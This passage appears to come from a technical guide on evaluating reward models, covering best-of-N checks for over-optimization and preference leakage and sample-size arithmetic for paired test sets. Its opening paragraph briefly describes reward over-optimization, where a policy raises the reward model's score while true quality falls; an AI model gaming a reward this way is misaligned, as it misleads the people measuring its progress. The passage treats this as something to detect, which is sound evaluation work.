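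In a best-of-N test, the model that scores the selected responses should be unrelated to the source of the labels, because preference leakage can otherwise look like progress. It helps to plot this independent score at N = 4, 16, 64 and 256, along with the average response length. If the reward model's score keeps rising while the independent score falls, over-optimization has begun. A method that passes this test still needs to be tested with a short reinforcement learning run and a blind comparison by people.

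### How many test pairs a two-point gain requires

Suppose the old reward model is right on 70% of pairs and the new one on 72%. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. If each model is tested on different pairs, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 0.02² ≈ 8,100.

The two tests together would take about as many pairs as the 16,038 human comparisons in Frick and colleagues' benchmark.

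Testing both models on the same pairs takes far fewer. Some pairs are easy and others are close to toss-ups, and chance differences in difficulty between two test sets can hide a small gain. With shared pairs, those differences cancel. Pairs that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the measured gain, so the noise comes only from pairs on which exactly one is right. If d is the share of such pairs,

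n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − 0.02²) / 0.02².

| Pairs on which exactly one model is right | Test pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 41% (unrelated errors) | 8,100 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 1,950 |
| 5% | 970 |

If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of pairs, a two-point gain means the new model alone is right on 6% and the old model alone on 4%. Among 1,950 pairs, that is about 117 pairs for the new model and 78 for the old. With only 1,000 pairs, the developer would miss a real two-point gain about half the time.

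Mistakes in the test labels also reduce the measured gain. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a real improvement of four points appears as two. Several pairs from the same prompt also provide less evidence than the same number from different prompts.

A large test set doesn't remove the variation between training sets. If the gain has a standard deviation of two points across random training sets of 500 labels, detecting an average gain of two points takes about ten training sets, even with unlimited test pairs.

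Few developers who are short of labels can set aside 2,000 pairs for testing. With about 460, they could detect a five-point gain if the two models disagree on 15% of pairs. To detect smaller gains, they would have to pool their test pairs with other developers. Otherwise, they would have to rely on published tests of the method.
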